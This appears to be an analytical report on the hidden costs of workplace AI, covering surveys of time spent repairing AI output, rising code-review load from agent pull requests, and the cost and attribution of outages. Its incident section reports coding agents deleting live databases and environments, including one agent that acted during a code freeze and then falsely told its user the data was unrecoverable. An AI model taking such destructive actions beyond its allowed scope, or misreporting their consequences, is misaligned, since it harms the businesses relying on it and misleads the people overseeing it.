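Session logs show that people often correct agents, but they rarely record how long the corrections take. Several companies have surveyed workers to find out. The results range from about 20 minutes a week to more than six hours, mostly because the surveys asked about different kinds of work.

The surveys cover AI output in general, such as drafts, summaries, analyses and code. None of their figures on repair time separates agents from chatbots. The figures also leave out repairs that nobody connects with AI, such as the clerk's work on the Harbor Dental invoices.

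### Fixing one's own AI output

Zapier, which sells software for connecting AI tools with other business applications, commissioned a survey of 1,100 American AI users at companies with at least 250 employees. *Most workers spend 3+ hours per week cleaning up AI workslop* (Boulette, 2026) reports that respondents averaged about 4.5 hours a week revising or redoing AI output. Eleven percent spent ten hours or more. Engineering, IT and data staff averaged five hours, while sales and customer support staff averaged three.

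In June 2026, the AI software company Glean published a larger survey, *The Work AI Index 2026* (Hinds, Hoffman and colleagues, 2026). It covered 6,000 full-time workers in the United States, Britain and Australia who do most of their work on a computer. They reported spending 6.4 hours a week making AI usable, which the researchers call "botsitting". That total includes 2.3 hours giving the AI background information, such as which file is the latest version. An employee would have to brief a human assistant too, so this is closer to a running cost than a cost of failure. Supervising the output took 2.2 hours and debugging it took 1.7, for a total of 3.9 hours of checking and rework.

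Two surveys of narrower kinds of work gave similar results. Foxit, which makes document software, surveyed 400 executives and 1,000 desk workers in Britain and the United States about AI in document work, according to IT Brief. In Foxit's *Research Finds 89% of Executives Say AI Boosts Productivity*, executives reported spending 4 hours and 20 minutes a week checking AI output, and other users reported 3 hours and 50 minutes. Optimizely, which sells marketing software, surveyed more than 2,000 marketing leaders and found that 76 percent spent at least three hours a week editing, fact-checking or correcting AI material, as Salivio (2026) reported in *Optimizely study finds marketers cut corners on AI*.

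### Fixing what colleagues send

The most quoted figure is that 37 percent of the time AI saves is lost to rework. It comes from *Beyond Productivity*, a January 2026 report by Workday, which sells personnel and finance software. The survey covered 3,200 people at organizations with at least $100 million in annual revenue. Half of the respondents were directors or more senior.

Workday asked people how much time they personally saved with AI each week and how much time they spent clarifying, correcting or rewriting poor AI output "received from others". The analysts took the midpoint of each answer range, totaled each set of answers and divided the total repair time by the total time saved.

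This comparison is reasonable for a whole firm, since the time one employee saves may create repair work for another. But it leaves out the time people spend fixing their own AI output, which is most of what Zapier and Glean measured. Workday (2026) nevertheless described the rework in its press release as fixing mistakes, rewriting content and double-checking output, without limiting it to colleagues' work. If respondents answered the question as written, 37 percent is too low a figure for all checking and repair.

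Workday also puts the loss at 1.5 weeks a year for each "highly engaged" employee. That is about 1.4 hours a week, assuming 40-hour weeks and 44 working weeks a year. A company blog post, also called *Beyond Productivity*, puts the loss at nearly two weeks a year and doesn't limit the figure to highly engaged employees.

The other well-known survey of this kind popularized the word "workslop", meaning AI-generated work that looks finished but lacks the substance to be useful, so the recipient has to redo it or find out what the sender meant. Researchers from Stanford University and the coaching company BetterUp published the results in Harvard Business Review in September 2025. According to the University of Melbourne's summary, *AI ‘workslop’ is creating unnecessary extra work*, 40 percent of US workers had received workslop from a colleague in the past month, and each instance took almost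 two hours to resolve. The researchers estimated that this would cost a firm of 10,000 people $9 million a year.

### What the $9 million assumes

The estimate is easier to judge when broken into parts:

| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| 40 percent of 10,000 employees | 4,000 recipients a month |
| $9 million divided by 12 months | $750,000 a month |
| $750,000 divided by 4,000 recipients | About $188 per recipient a month |

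A monthly cost of $188 per recipient values their time at about $94 an hour if each deals with one two-hour instance a month. At $60 an hour, $188 covers about three hours, or one and a half instances. The total therefore depends on wages, how often the same person receives workslop, and the 40 percent.

At $60 an hour, $9 million equals 150,000 hours of work. Across 10,000 employees, that is 15 hours each per year, or about 20 minutes a week. The firm would be losing a little under 1 percent of its working time.

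The calculation assumes that every employee is equally likely to receive workslop, although a firm with many warehouse workers would probably see less of it. It also assumes that the surveyed month was typical. More importantly, the result is a gross cost. It does not subtract the time senders saved, and it compares workslop with good work rather than with what those colleagues would have sent without AI, some of which would also have been bad. The estimate would be higher if it included the senders' own checking and any damage from workslop that reached customers.

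### Percentages of what?

Hinds and colleagues report that botsitting takes up 37 percent of the time people spend with AI, a figure unrelated to Workday's 37 percent. Botsitting time equals 58 percent of the 11 hours a week that the same workers said AI saved them, or 16 percent of a 40-hour week.

Tech.co, a business technology site, mixes up two of these denominators. It asked 300 owners and top executives of small and medium-sized businesses how much time they spent reviewing, editing or fact-checking for every hour of AI use. The average was 16 minutes, or 26 percent of the hour. But the site also says that rework takes 26 percent of the time AI saves. *Survey* (Mousicos, 2026), the site's news report on the results, gives one version in the headline and the other in the text.

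Tech.co's question supports reading the 26 percent only as a share of the time spent using AI, not of the time saved. If a business owner uses AI for ten hours a week and saves five, rework would therefore take 2.6 hours, more than half the saving, rather than 1.3 hours.

Press coverage of these surveys has added more errors. Foxit's ordinary users reported saving 3.6 hours a week and spending 3 hours and 50 minutes on checking, a net loss of 14 minutes. TechRadar's *How much time is AI really saving your workers?* reported this as a gain of 14 minutes. IT Brew's *AI rework is a nagging problem, even as technology booms* described Workday's respondents as people in the tech sector, although Workday did not limit its survey to that sector.

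Hours are easier to compare than percentages:

| Survey | What people counted | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Glean | Giving context, supervising, debugging and cleaning up | 6.4 hours a week (3.9 for supervising and debugging) |
| Zapier | Revising or redoing AI output | 4.5 hours a week |
| Foxit | Checking AI output | 4.3 hours a week for executives, 3.8 for others |
| Optimizely | Editing, fact-checking or correcting | At least 3 hours a week for 76 percent |
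| Workday | Fixing poor AI output from others | About 1.4 hours a week for "highly engaged" employees |
| BetterUp and Stanford | Dealing with workslop from colleagues | About 20 minutes a week, averaged over all employees and at $60 an hour |
| Tech.co | Reviewing, editing or fact-checking | 16 minutes per hour of AI use |

Survey estimates differ mostly because they cover two kinds of repair. People report spending around four hours a week repairing AI output they generated themselves and much less repairing output from colleagues. The lower figures therefore don't contradict the higher ones, and a firm would have to pay for both kinds of repair.

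### Does "time saved" already include the checking?

Foxit subtracts checking time from time saved and concludes that executives gain only 16 minutes a week. This is valid only if the executives hadn't already deducted checking time from the savings they reported. Someone asked "how much time does AI save you?" may well deduct it before answering. Executives who did so gained 4.6 hours a week, and Foxit's calculation counts their checking time twice. Workday's 37 percent figure has a similar weakness, because people may already have allowed for some repairs when they estimated their savings.

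The U.S. Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026) reports on a survey that asked people who had used AI at work in the past week how many more hours they would have needed to finish their work without it. This question is better because finishing the work would normally include checking it, so the answers should be close to a net saving. A quarter said less than an hour, and another 31 percent said one to two hours.

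Surveys by companies show much larger time savings. In *AI at Work* (2026), a survey of almost 9,000 regular AI users by the consulting firm BCG, 52 percent reported saving at least eight hours a week. The Census Bureau's figures are lower partly because it also counted occasional users.

Glean may have calculated its 11 hours from another figure in its survey. Its respondents said that AI automates 27 percent of their work output, and 27 percent of a 40-hour week is about 11 hours. If it did, the 11 hours represent work that AI produced, not time that workers saved, and any ratio of repair time to time saved that uses this figure would be too low.

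### How well do people judge their own time?

All these surveys ask people to remember how they spent their time, and people can be badly wrong about that. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, tested this in a 2025 trial with 16 experienced programmers, who completed 246 tasks on software projects they knew well. For each task, METR randomly assigned whether they could use AI. Afterwards, the programmers believed that AI had cut their time by about 20 percent, but tasks had taken 19 percent longer on average with AI.

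The slowdown was measured with the tools of early 2025. METR began another experiment that August, in which programmers from the first trial took an estimated 18 percent less time with AI and new recruits took 4 percent less. Both estimates were uncertain enough to be consistent with no change. METR also thought the estimates probably understated the benefit, because some programmers refused to take part or held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. Better tools have not removed the problem of people misjudging their own work, however. Programmers in the first trial misjudged work they had just finished, and survey respondents have to estimate a typical week, which is probably harder.

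The trial doesn't show whether people underestimate or overestimate repair time in particular. They may forget dozens of two-minute corrections, or treat one infuriating afternoon as normal. Paul Leonardi, a co-author of Glean's survey, says in the Miami Herald's *AI is cutting hours of office work* that most people don't realize how much time they spend working on the tools. If so, the survey's figures may be unreliable, because it asked people to estimate that time.

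Checking is also hard to separate from other work. In *AI Is Still So Riddled With Errors* (Wilkins, 2026), Karen Feigh, a professor of cognitive engineering at Georgia Tech, says people generally know when something they are creating is done, but "when to stop verification is less obvious". An analyst who spends an hour rereading a report and improving its argument may count all of that time as checking, or none of it.

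Workday's report says in one place that 77 percent of a group of heavy AI users check AI output more rigorously than human work, and in another that the same 77 percent check it with "the same or more rigor". The difference matters because someone who checks both equally may spend no extra time because of AI, since a colleague's draft would have needed the same review.

### The sponsors and their remedies

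Most of the sponsors sell products meant to reduce the problem they measured. Zapier, which sells AI orchestration tools for coordinating AI across different applications, reports that 97 percent of workers with access to such tools say AI makes them more productive. Glean blames much of the botsitting on AI that lacks company information, which Glean's product supplies. Workday recommends updating job descriptions and investing in training, which fits its business of selling personnel software.

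This gives sponsors a reason to count hours broadly and choose the most alarming denominator, though it doesn't mean the hours are wrong. The evidence for the sponsors' remedies is weaker than that for the problem. In Glean's survey, workers whose AI tools could reach the information they needed spent only 9 percent less of their AI time on botsitting. Companies that provide such tools may also differ from others in many ways.

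### When repair is worth the time

Spending four hours on repair can be worthwhile if AI saves more time than that. In Zapier's survey, 92 percent of respondents said AI made them more productive, although nearly all of them had to revise its output. Workers with AI training from their employer spent five hours a week on revisions, compared with two for those without any training. Yet 94 percent of the trained workers reported a productivity gain, compared with 69 percent of the untrained. Boulette attributes the extra revision time to trained people using AI more and for harder work.

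A Tech.co survey of business leaders found a similar pattern. Among those who spent less than five minutes checking per hour of AI use, 59 percent saved only two hours a week, and those who saved the most tended to check more. The groups were small, and the survey can't show that checking caused the savings, but the results suggest that a low repair figure doesn't prove that a firm's AI works well.

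The figure, like the verification tax, may also be low because people have stopped checking. Hinds and colleagues found that 39 percent of workers sometimes deliver AI-assisted work they haven't fully checked, and 12 percent deliver output they believe is wrong.

Measurements of completed work avoid part of this problem. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* cites studies that found productivity gains of 14 to 15 percent in customer support and 26 percent in software development. If a support worker resolves 14 percent more requests per hour, that figure already accounts for the time she spent correcting the AI, but not for any time a colleague later spends correcting her answers.

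Even by Workday's headline figure, employees keep 63 percent of the time they save. That is hard to reconcile with the company's statement that only 14 percent of employees consistently get a net-positive outcome. Workday may have sorted people by how much time they saved and how much fixing they did, then counted only those who did well on both. Someone who saved seven hours and spent three on repairs would then fall outside the 14 percent, despite being four hours ahead.

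### What the surveys support

For people who use AI regularly in desk jobs, one to six hours a week is a reasonable range for checking and fixing their own AI output. Most estimates are near four hours, or a tenth of a 40-hour week. At $60 an hour, that costs $10,560 over 44 working weeks. The programmer who makes ten three-minute corrections a day spends 2.5 hours a week on them, which is within the range.

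Multiplying these amounts by a firm's total headcount would give too high a figure, because the surveys mostly questioned AI users, and the Census Bureau found that 55 percent of US workers had used AI for at least one of 11 work tasks. Booking the whole amount as a loss would also overstate the loss, since some of the checking would have happened anyway and much of the rest may be worth its cost.

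A time-use study could replace much of this guesswork. Researchers could ask workers at random moments what they were doing, or record their screens with permission. They would sort the time into instructing the AI, checking its work and redoing it, and note whether the output came from a colleague. They would also need to observe similar work done without AI, to measure how much checking and repair people do anyway. For agents, they would need the logs to trace each repair to its cause.

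In its 2025 trial, METR labeled screen recordings to see how programmers spent their time. When they could use AI, they spent about 9 percent of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output. That would be 3.6 hours in a 40-hour week of such work, which is close to what the surveys found, though the comparison rests on only 16 programmers using early tools.

Simple activity counts would be less useful because they can't show, for example, which emails were about an AI mistake. *AI promised supreme productivity, but it's actually straining workloads for employees* (Burleigh, 2026) reported that time spent on email had doubled and focused work sessions had fallen by 9 percent. A cheaper improvement would be to add a question on repairs to an independent survey. The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* describes one candidate, a nationally representative survey in which economists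 Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming ask Americans every quarter about their use of AI.

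## Do faster agents move costs onto reviewers and maintainers?

Software projects record who proposed each change, who reviewed it, how long it waited and whether anyone later undid it. These records are better than surveys, which rely on people's memory of how they spent their time. Researchers can use the records to trace who has to check and maintain the extra code that agents produce.

### A company that ordered twice the output

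In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to double their productivity within a year by using AI. The measure was merged pull requests per engineer per month. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies the results using records of 802 programmers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

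The company reached that point in ten months. Its active programmers averaged 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, when about 90 percent of pull requests carried the company's "created by AI" label. The typical pull request also grew from 35 changed lines to 61, so programmers had not just split the same work into smaller pieces. The researchers estimate that AI multiplied output by between 1.5 and 2.09. The range is wide because part of the increase came for everyone at once in early 2026, and they can't tell how much of that part was due to AI. The company also paid for unlimited use of AI tools, so other firms would probably gain less.

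The number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold, so there were about twice as many pull requests per reviewer. The company filled most of the gap with automated reviewers, which are AI programs that read a change and comment on it. They covered about 19 percent of pull requests before the order and 84 percent by the end. The share that a person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent.

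Human review also became thinner. The share of pull requests on which a reviewer wrote at least one comment fell from 39 to 21 percent, while silent approvals, with no written comment, stayed near 50 percent. Applying these shares to the growth in volume gives a rough picture of where the extra work went:

| For every 100 pull requests before the order | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Human review with a written comment | 39 | 65 |
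| Silent human approval | 50 | 145 |
| No human review | 11 | 100 |
| Total | 100 | 310 |

The median reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month and approved about twice as many without comment as before. The number of pull requests that no person reviewed rose the most, about ninefold.

Programmers also waited longer. After the order, AI-authored pull requests took about 20 percent longer to get from the first human review to a decision than other pull requests of similar size by the same programmer in the same month. They drew slightly more comments but no more rounds of revision, which suggests that the delay came from slow reviewing rather than extra repairs. Before the surge, the slowest tenth of pull requests with written comments took more than about 63 hours from start to finish. That threshold peaked near 114 hours and was still about 73 in 2026. The company's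 overall times recovered, but mainly because more changes skipped this queue.

### Did quality hold, or did the check weaken?

Two common measures of quality changed little. The share of pull requests that programmers merged fell from 91 to 85 percent, which the researchers call essentially flat. The share that were reverts, which undo an earlier change, fell slightly.

Code quality may have held steady. Agents may have written better code, and automated reviewers may have caught mistakes before a person looked. A reviewer can also approve a change without comment after reading it carefully and finding nothing wrong. He and colleagues found that in the two weeks after an AI-authored change, its author was no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the same project.

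Alternatively, review may have weakened without the merge and revert rates showing it. Reviewers decide what gets merged, so lenient reviewers would keep the merge rate high. Reverts happen only when someone notices a fault, and people who have not read the code may notice fewer faults. Programmers can also repair a fault with a new change instead of undoing the old one. Bug fixes per programmer grew 2.6 times, compared with 1.8 times for pull requests in general, but the researchers couldn't tell whether the fixes addressed old faults or new ones.

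An invented example shows why the revert rate can't settle the question:

| Per 100 changes | Before AI | Better code, lighter review | Same code, weaker check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty | 10 | 5 | 10 |
| Caught in review | 6 | 1 | 2 |
| Escaped | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Noticed later and reverted | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Still in the product | 2 | 2 | 6 |

The revert rate is 2 percent in every column, although the last company has three times as many faults left in its product.

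Better data could distinguish between the two readings. The company could have experts examine a random sample of silently approved and unreviewed changes without knowing who wrote them. Auditing 200 changes at half an hour each would take 100 hours. The company could also plant known errors in test changes to measure how many its reviewers catch, and trace each bug fix and customer complaint back to the change that caused the problem. The cleanest test would be to randomly assign similar changes to full or light review and follow both groups for a year.

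So far, the evidence for thinner human review is much stronger than the evidence about quality. He et al. conclude that quality did not drop suddenly, but they don't rule out a slower decline.

### Why much more code yields few more releases

A merged change is still some way from a finished product. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, tracked more than 100,000 programmers on GitHub, a site that hosts software projects. They compared each programmer who adopted an AI tool with a similar programmer in the same week one year earlier. These are the combined effects of code completion, agents that work alongside the programmer, and agents that work alone:

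| Output | Multiple of the level without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

In other words, commits rose 180 percent, but releases, the packaged versions that users can install, rose only 30 percent.

The researchers explain the drop with a weak-link model, in which each stage of production combines the output of the previous stage with human work. The two are poor substitutes, because no amount of unreviewed code can stand in for a review. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which is zero when two inputs are useful only in fixed proportions and rises as one becomes a better replacement for the other. Demirer and colleagues estimate it at 0.25. If code X and human work H matter equally and both start at 1, the output of a stage is:

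Y = [½X^(−3) + ½H^(−3)]^(−1/3)

The equal weights are an assumption for this example. Doubling the code while human work stays the same raises output by 21 percent, and even unlimited code would raise it by only 26 percent. Doubling both inputs would double output. Once code is easy to produce, a firm therefore gains little from producing more of it unless it also finds more time for review and the other human stages.

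The drop from commits to releases does not measure waste, because a release may contain more improvements than it used to, and some of the extra code goes into experiments that nobody meant to release. The public data also leave out software that companies build for internal use. Demirer and colleagues looked at four app marketplaces and found that the number of new apps had generally risen since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months had not risen in any of them. The new apps may be poor, or people may not have found them yet.

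### The first 90 days after a merge

If agents leave hidden faults in code, maintainers should have to return to it more often. In *Not All Agents Are Equal*, Kraishan (2026) tested this on 37,623 pull requests from public projects, 33,596 opened by five agents and the rest by people, and followed the merged ones for 90 days.

Revert rates varied by agent. The rate was 11.5 percent for people's changes, 6.1 percent for OpenAI Codex's and 14.5 percent for Devin's. The rates for GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code were between 10.5 and 12.5 percent, too close to the human rate to call different. None of the five agents' code needed more follow-up work per changed line than people's code did. Claude Code's appeared to need far less, but its typical pull request was almost ten times as long as a person's, and dividing by length makes long changes look better. The raw number of follow-up changes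 was about the same for Claude Code's work as for people's.

These agents date from July 2025 or earlier, and programmers chose which tasks to give them. The revert count is also rough. It counts later changes to the pull request's most-edited file whose descriptions look like reverts, and some of these may revert someone else's work. Even so, the study is evidence against a general surge of repairs in the first three months, though it can't detect faults that surface later.

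### How much review do agents' changes get?

*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) examined review records for 33,596 agent pull requests from the same database. About 61 percent had no recorded review. Agents alone reviewed 7,625 (23 percent), and a person took part in reviewing 5,350 (16 percent). The true share reviewed by a person is probably higher, since a programmer who reads an agent's work and merges it without comment leaves no review record.

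Codex had the lowest revert rate in Kraishan's data, but only 5.4 percent of its pull requests had review records, compared with 51.2 percent of Copilot's. Codex may have written safer code or received easier tasks, or fewer people may have been looking for its mistakes. Its low revert rate is therefore as hard to interpret as the low rate at the company that doubled its output.

*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found that agents' pull requests still get less review than people's, but that the gap has narrowed over time. Among projects that merge some changes without review, 69 percent of agents' changes to tests skipped review, compared with 25 percent of their bug fixes. For people's changes, the share was between 8 and 14 percent for every type of change. Reviewers on these projects seem to save their attention for riskier work, which is sensible when a mistake in a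 test does less harm than a mistake in the product.

Changes that do get reviewed may still get less attention. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) found that leading open-source AI projects had fewer human review comments per line of code as output grew, with far lower rates for automated accounts. Reviewers may be spreading their time more thinly, but longer code would also lower comments per line even if reviewers worked as hard as before.

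### Who absorbs the extra work?

Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, surveyed 239 people in 31 countries who had reviewed code. Of these, 78 percent said more pull requests had needed review since AI-authored ones became common in their projects, and 58 percent called the increase moderate or significant. The researchers recruited many respondents from projects where agents were already active, so the figures may not apply to programmers in general.

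Most respondents did not object to AI authorship itself, but they wanted a clear purpose, a limited scope, evidence of testing, and a person who would answer questions and maintain the code. When these are missing, reviewers are left with work that Rahman and colleagues call "reviewability debt". Suppose a programmer submits an agent's 400-line change with the description "improves performance". The reviewer has to work out what was slow, why the agent chose this solution and whether it breaks anything else, because the programmer saved time by not doing so.

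Inside a firm, the person who submits an agent's work and the person who reviews it are on the same payroll. In open-source projects, the maintainers who review the work are often volunteers, and the person who submits it may have no other connection to the project, so the extra reviewing is an externality in the full sense. In January 2026, cURL, a widely used program for transferring data, stopped paying rewards for reports of security flaws after many poor AI-generated reports had taken up much of its maintainers' time and turned up few real problems.

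Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, found similar pressures at a large multinational software company, where they interviewed 24 programmers and surveyed 2,590. Reviewers complained about the number and size of pull requests and about authors who took too little responsibility for them. Seventy-one percent said their reviews had shifted toward broader questions such as design and purpose, which may be a good use of their time if automated tools reliably catch small mistakes. But half said review had become less valuable for learning new ways to write code, while 28 percent disagreed. If programmers do learn less from review, the company may later have fewer people who can review its code well.

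### Do automated reviewers relieve people?

Automated review costs little and takes minutes, but it may not solve the problem. Xu, Medappa and Tunc (2026), in *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?*, studied open-source maintainers who began using GitHub's Copilot Reviewer in 2025. They compared 689 maintainers who used it with others who had not yet adopted it or never did.

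After projects adopted AI review, maintainers reviewed about 10 percent more pull requests, and each pull request had about 14 percent more review comments. Quick feedback seems to have encouraged people to submit more. The increase in submissions from human accounts soon faded, and their number later fell below the comparison group's, while submissions from automated accounts kept rising. Human submissions that the AI had reviewed were merged slightly faster than those it hadn't, but AI-reviewed submissions from automated accounts took longer.

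Most of these automated accounts followed fixed rules, for example to propose routine updates. AI agents accounted for only 1.7 percent of all pull requests, so the study is better evidence about AI as a reviewer than as an author. Some maintainers may also have adopted the tool because they expected more work. Still, programmers in Newman and colleagues' survey who used AI for review did not find it easier to keep up with the volume.

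An automated review may also fail to evaluate the change. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) examined 2,870 pull requests that changed the files telling agents how to behave in a project. Both author and reviewer were known for 2,675 of them. AI wrote and reviewed 417 of these, and was the only reviewer for 148. The paper uses "review hollowing" to describe reviews that never address the change to these files. More than two-thirds of the changes were part of larger pull requests, where a reviewer could comment on the code without mentioning the agent's new instructions. A coverage figure such as 84 percent would include pull requests reviewed this way.

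### Are releases becoming less stable?

If weaker checks let more faults through, software should fail more often after release. Google's *2025 State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025), the annual report of the DORA research program, surveyed software professionals about this in June and July. According to its main estimates, as quoted by the analyst firm RedMonk, people who use AI more report delivering more software and better code, but also more instability. DORA uses "instability" to mean that releases more often cause failures or need unplanned fixes.

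Google Cloud (2025) explains that faster development exposes weaknesses later in the process, especially where automated testing is poor. That fits the weak-link model, but the survey can't prove it, because the answers are self-reported and teams that adopt AI quickly may take more risks in general. The survey also predates most of the surge that He and colleagues recorded. DORA followed up in May 2026 with a report on AI's return on investment. According to the DevOps Paradox podcast episode *What the DORA AI ROI Report Really Says* (2026), the report describes a dip in productivity during the first one to three months, before output climbs.

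InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026) reports that Spotify reviewed its quality controls after its monthly merged changes more than doubled. The company changed its testing, its monitoring, and its capacity to undo faulty releases. A firm that does this spends more on prevention and checking in the hope of avoiding failures later.

### Which costs move, and which are still missing?

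The clearest transfer of costs is from the people who produce code to the people who review it, and it can be large compared with the bill for the agent. The median programmer surveyed by Newman and colleagues spent 6 to 10 hours a week on review, which costs $1,440 to $2,400 over four weeks at $60 an hour. The company that doubled its output was spending $856 a month per programmer on Claude Code by April 2026. The two figures come from different firms, and much of the review would have happened without AI. Counts of merged pull requests don't show the transfer because they include the programmer's extra output but not the reviewer's time.

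The evidence that faster agents defer costs is weaker. The 90-day study found no general rise in repairs, while DORA's respondents reported more instability. The cost of unfamiliar code may take longer to appear. If a fault surfaces next year in a change that nobody read, whoever repairs it will have to work out what the code does, perhaps after the programmer who requested it has left.

The records also leave out several terms of the cost formula. They show how long a pull request waited, but not how many minutes a reviewer spent on it, what share of faults reviewers caught, or what customer losses and service failures cost. The company in the study by He and colleagues therefore knows that its output doubled, but it can't determine from these records whether the average change now costs more or less than before.

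## What do serious incidents cost, and what do firms name as the cause?

Public evidence on the cost of serious failures comes from news reports, leaked documents and company statements. These accounts rarely include a monetary figure, and the people involved often disagree about what caused the failure.

### Amazon's retail outages

Amazon's retail website had several outages in the first week of March 2026. On March 2, customers saw wrong delivery times at checkout, and Amazon reportedly lost about 120,000 orders. On March 5, shoppers could not check out or see prices for about six hours, and Amazon reportedly lost another 6.3 million orders. Canadian Occupational Safety's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* gives both figures, which come from internal documents that Business Insider obtained. Amazon's public statement on the outages gives no order counts.

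Only the smaller outage seems to have involved an AI tool. OpenClawAI, a blog that draws on Business Insider's report, links the March 2 outage to Amazon Q, the company's AI coding assistant, and attributes the March 5 outage to a software change that bypassed Amazon's safety checks. Amazon said that only one incident had involved AI tools but didn't say which. If the blog is right, the outage linked to AI accounts for less than 2 percent of the 6.42 million lost orders. This was easy to miss in news coverage. For example, *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) describes the six-hour outage under a headline attributing the website's crashes to an AI agent's bad advice.

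Many customers whose orders fail come back later, so lost orders overstate lost sales. Suppose Amazon makes a $5 profit on an average order and 80 percent of these customers returned. The March 5 outage would then have cost $6.3 million in profit and the March 2 outage $120,000. If nobody returned, the losses would be five times as large. The $5 and 80 percent are invented, and nobody outside Amazon can convert the order counts into money without the real figures.

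Sellers also bore some of the cost. Ordoro (2026), which sells software to online merchants, relayed a report that several sellers' advertising campaigns kept running during the outage, so they paid for clicks from customers who could not complete a purchase. Amazon's own loss is hard to see in its results. Amazon (2026) reported that the number of items its stores sold grew 15 percent in the quarter that included the outages, the fastest growth since the end of the Covid lockdowns.

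Amazon then began a 90-day "code safety reset" for about 335 systems that customers depend on directly. Engineers reportedly had to get more approvals for critical changes, document them more fully and pass automated checks. If each system had ten such changes a week and each change took an extra half hour at $60 an hour, the reset would cost about $1.3 million in working time. The reset reportedly covered critical changes whether or not AI was involved, so even a firm with careful records would struggle to say how much of this cost was due to AI.

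Amazon said that in the one incident that involved AI, an AI tool gave inaccurate advice drawn from an outdated internal wiki, an engineer followed the advice, and Amazon's systems let the mistake spread further than it should have. The company called this "user error" and said that none of the outages involved AI-written code.

An earlier internal briefing note put more weight on AI. It listed new uses of generative AI, for which safeguards were not yet fully established, among the contributing factors, according to Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026). The Financial Times saw two versions of the note and reported that someone had removed a reference to AI-assisted changes before the meeting. Outsiders can't tell whether the deletion corrected a mistake or protected a product from blame.

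### The AWS outage involving Kiro

A smaller outage in December 2025 led to a more direct dispute. It affected Amazon's cloud computing business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), and involved Kiro, an AI coding agent that Amazon also sells to customers. The Financial Times reported on the outage, citing four people familiar with the matter, and Amazon publicly rebutted the report. GeekWire summarized both the report and the rebuttal.

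| | Financial Times | Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| What went wrong | Engineers let Kiro make changes, and it chose to "delete and recreate the environment" | A user had misconfigured the access controls |
| Extent | A 13-hour interruption | One cost-tracking service in one of 39 regions, with no customer inquiries |
| Role of AI | A senior employee called the outages "entirely foreseeable" because engineers had let the agent act without human intervention | The same problem could occur with any developer tool or manual action |
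| Second incident | Employees said AI tools had recently been involved in another disruption | It happened elsewhere in Amazon, not in AWS |

The two accounts conflict less than the tone of the rebuttal suggests. Amazon did not deny in its statement that Kiro had deleted the environment, and the newspaper's original story had already included the company's view that this was user error. The agent could have deleted the environment and also had access it should not have had, so the main disagreement is over which to call the cause.

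Both sides may have reasons for naming the cause they do. Amazon would find it harder to sell Kiro if customers thought the agent had caused an outage. Gizmodo reports that some Amazon engineers resented pressure to use Kiro over competing tools, so employees who spoke to the press may have had their own complaints. AWS wrote an internal report on the cause but never released it, according to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*.

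Amazon has since required peer review for access to live systems. If the outage was as minor as the company says, these reviews could eventually cost more than the outage did. They might still be worthwhile if they prevent a larger outage.

### PocketOS and Replit

In April 2026, a coding agent deleted PocketOS's live database and its backups in about nine seconds, with a single command to the cloud provider Railway. PocketOS is a small company that makes software for car rental firms. Its founder, Jer Crane, said the agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, had been doing a routine task in a test environment. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Claude-Powered AI Agent Deletes Production Database in 9 Seconds* reports that the disruption lasted more than 30 hours and effectively stopped business for some of PocketOS's clients.

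Crane blamed both the agent and Railway, whose system erased the backups along with the database, according to Tom's Hardware's *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds*. A follow-up by Tom's Hardware reported that Railway later recovered the data, apparently in full, and changed its deletion policy. The recovery greatly reduced the cost of the agent's mistake, but a full estimate would still include the time PocketOS spent on the crisis, the rental firms' lost business and Railway's recovery work. PocketOS's own books would show only the cost of its own time and any compensation it paid.

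In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing an agent made by the software company Replit. He had declared a code freeze, which meant nobody was to change the live system. But the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies, Fortune reported. It then told Lemkin that he could not restore the earlier version, but he recovered the data by hand. If he had believed the agent, he might have spent weeks rebuilding the records.

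Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and did not blame Lemkin. The company began separating test databases from live ones automatically, improved its tools for restoring data, and started work on a planning mode that stops the agent from making changes. Replit thus accepted that its agent had failed, but its main remedies were to limit the damage the agent could do and make it easier to undo.

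### Three labels for the same event

A firm could record many of these incidents as an access-control error, a staff error or an agent failure. For example, an agent that saves a firm $20,000 a year might delete a database that costs $30,000 to restore. If the agent had more access than it needed and an engineer had approved its plan without reading it, the firm could name any of the three as the cause.

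| Label | Apparent value of the agent that year | Who takes the blame for the $30,000 | Likely remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access-control error | $20,000 gain | The team that manages access | Narrower permissions |
| Staff error | $20,000 gain | The engineer's team | Training, stricter approval |
| Agent failure | $10,000 loss | The agent | A different agent, or none |

The firm loses $10,000 in every row, but the loss counts against the agent only in the last row. The other two labels could therefore lead a manager to expand the agent's use.

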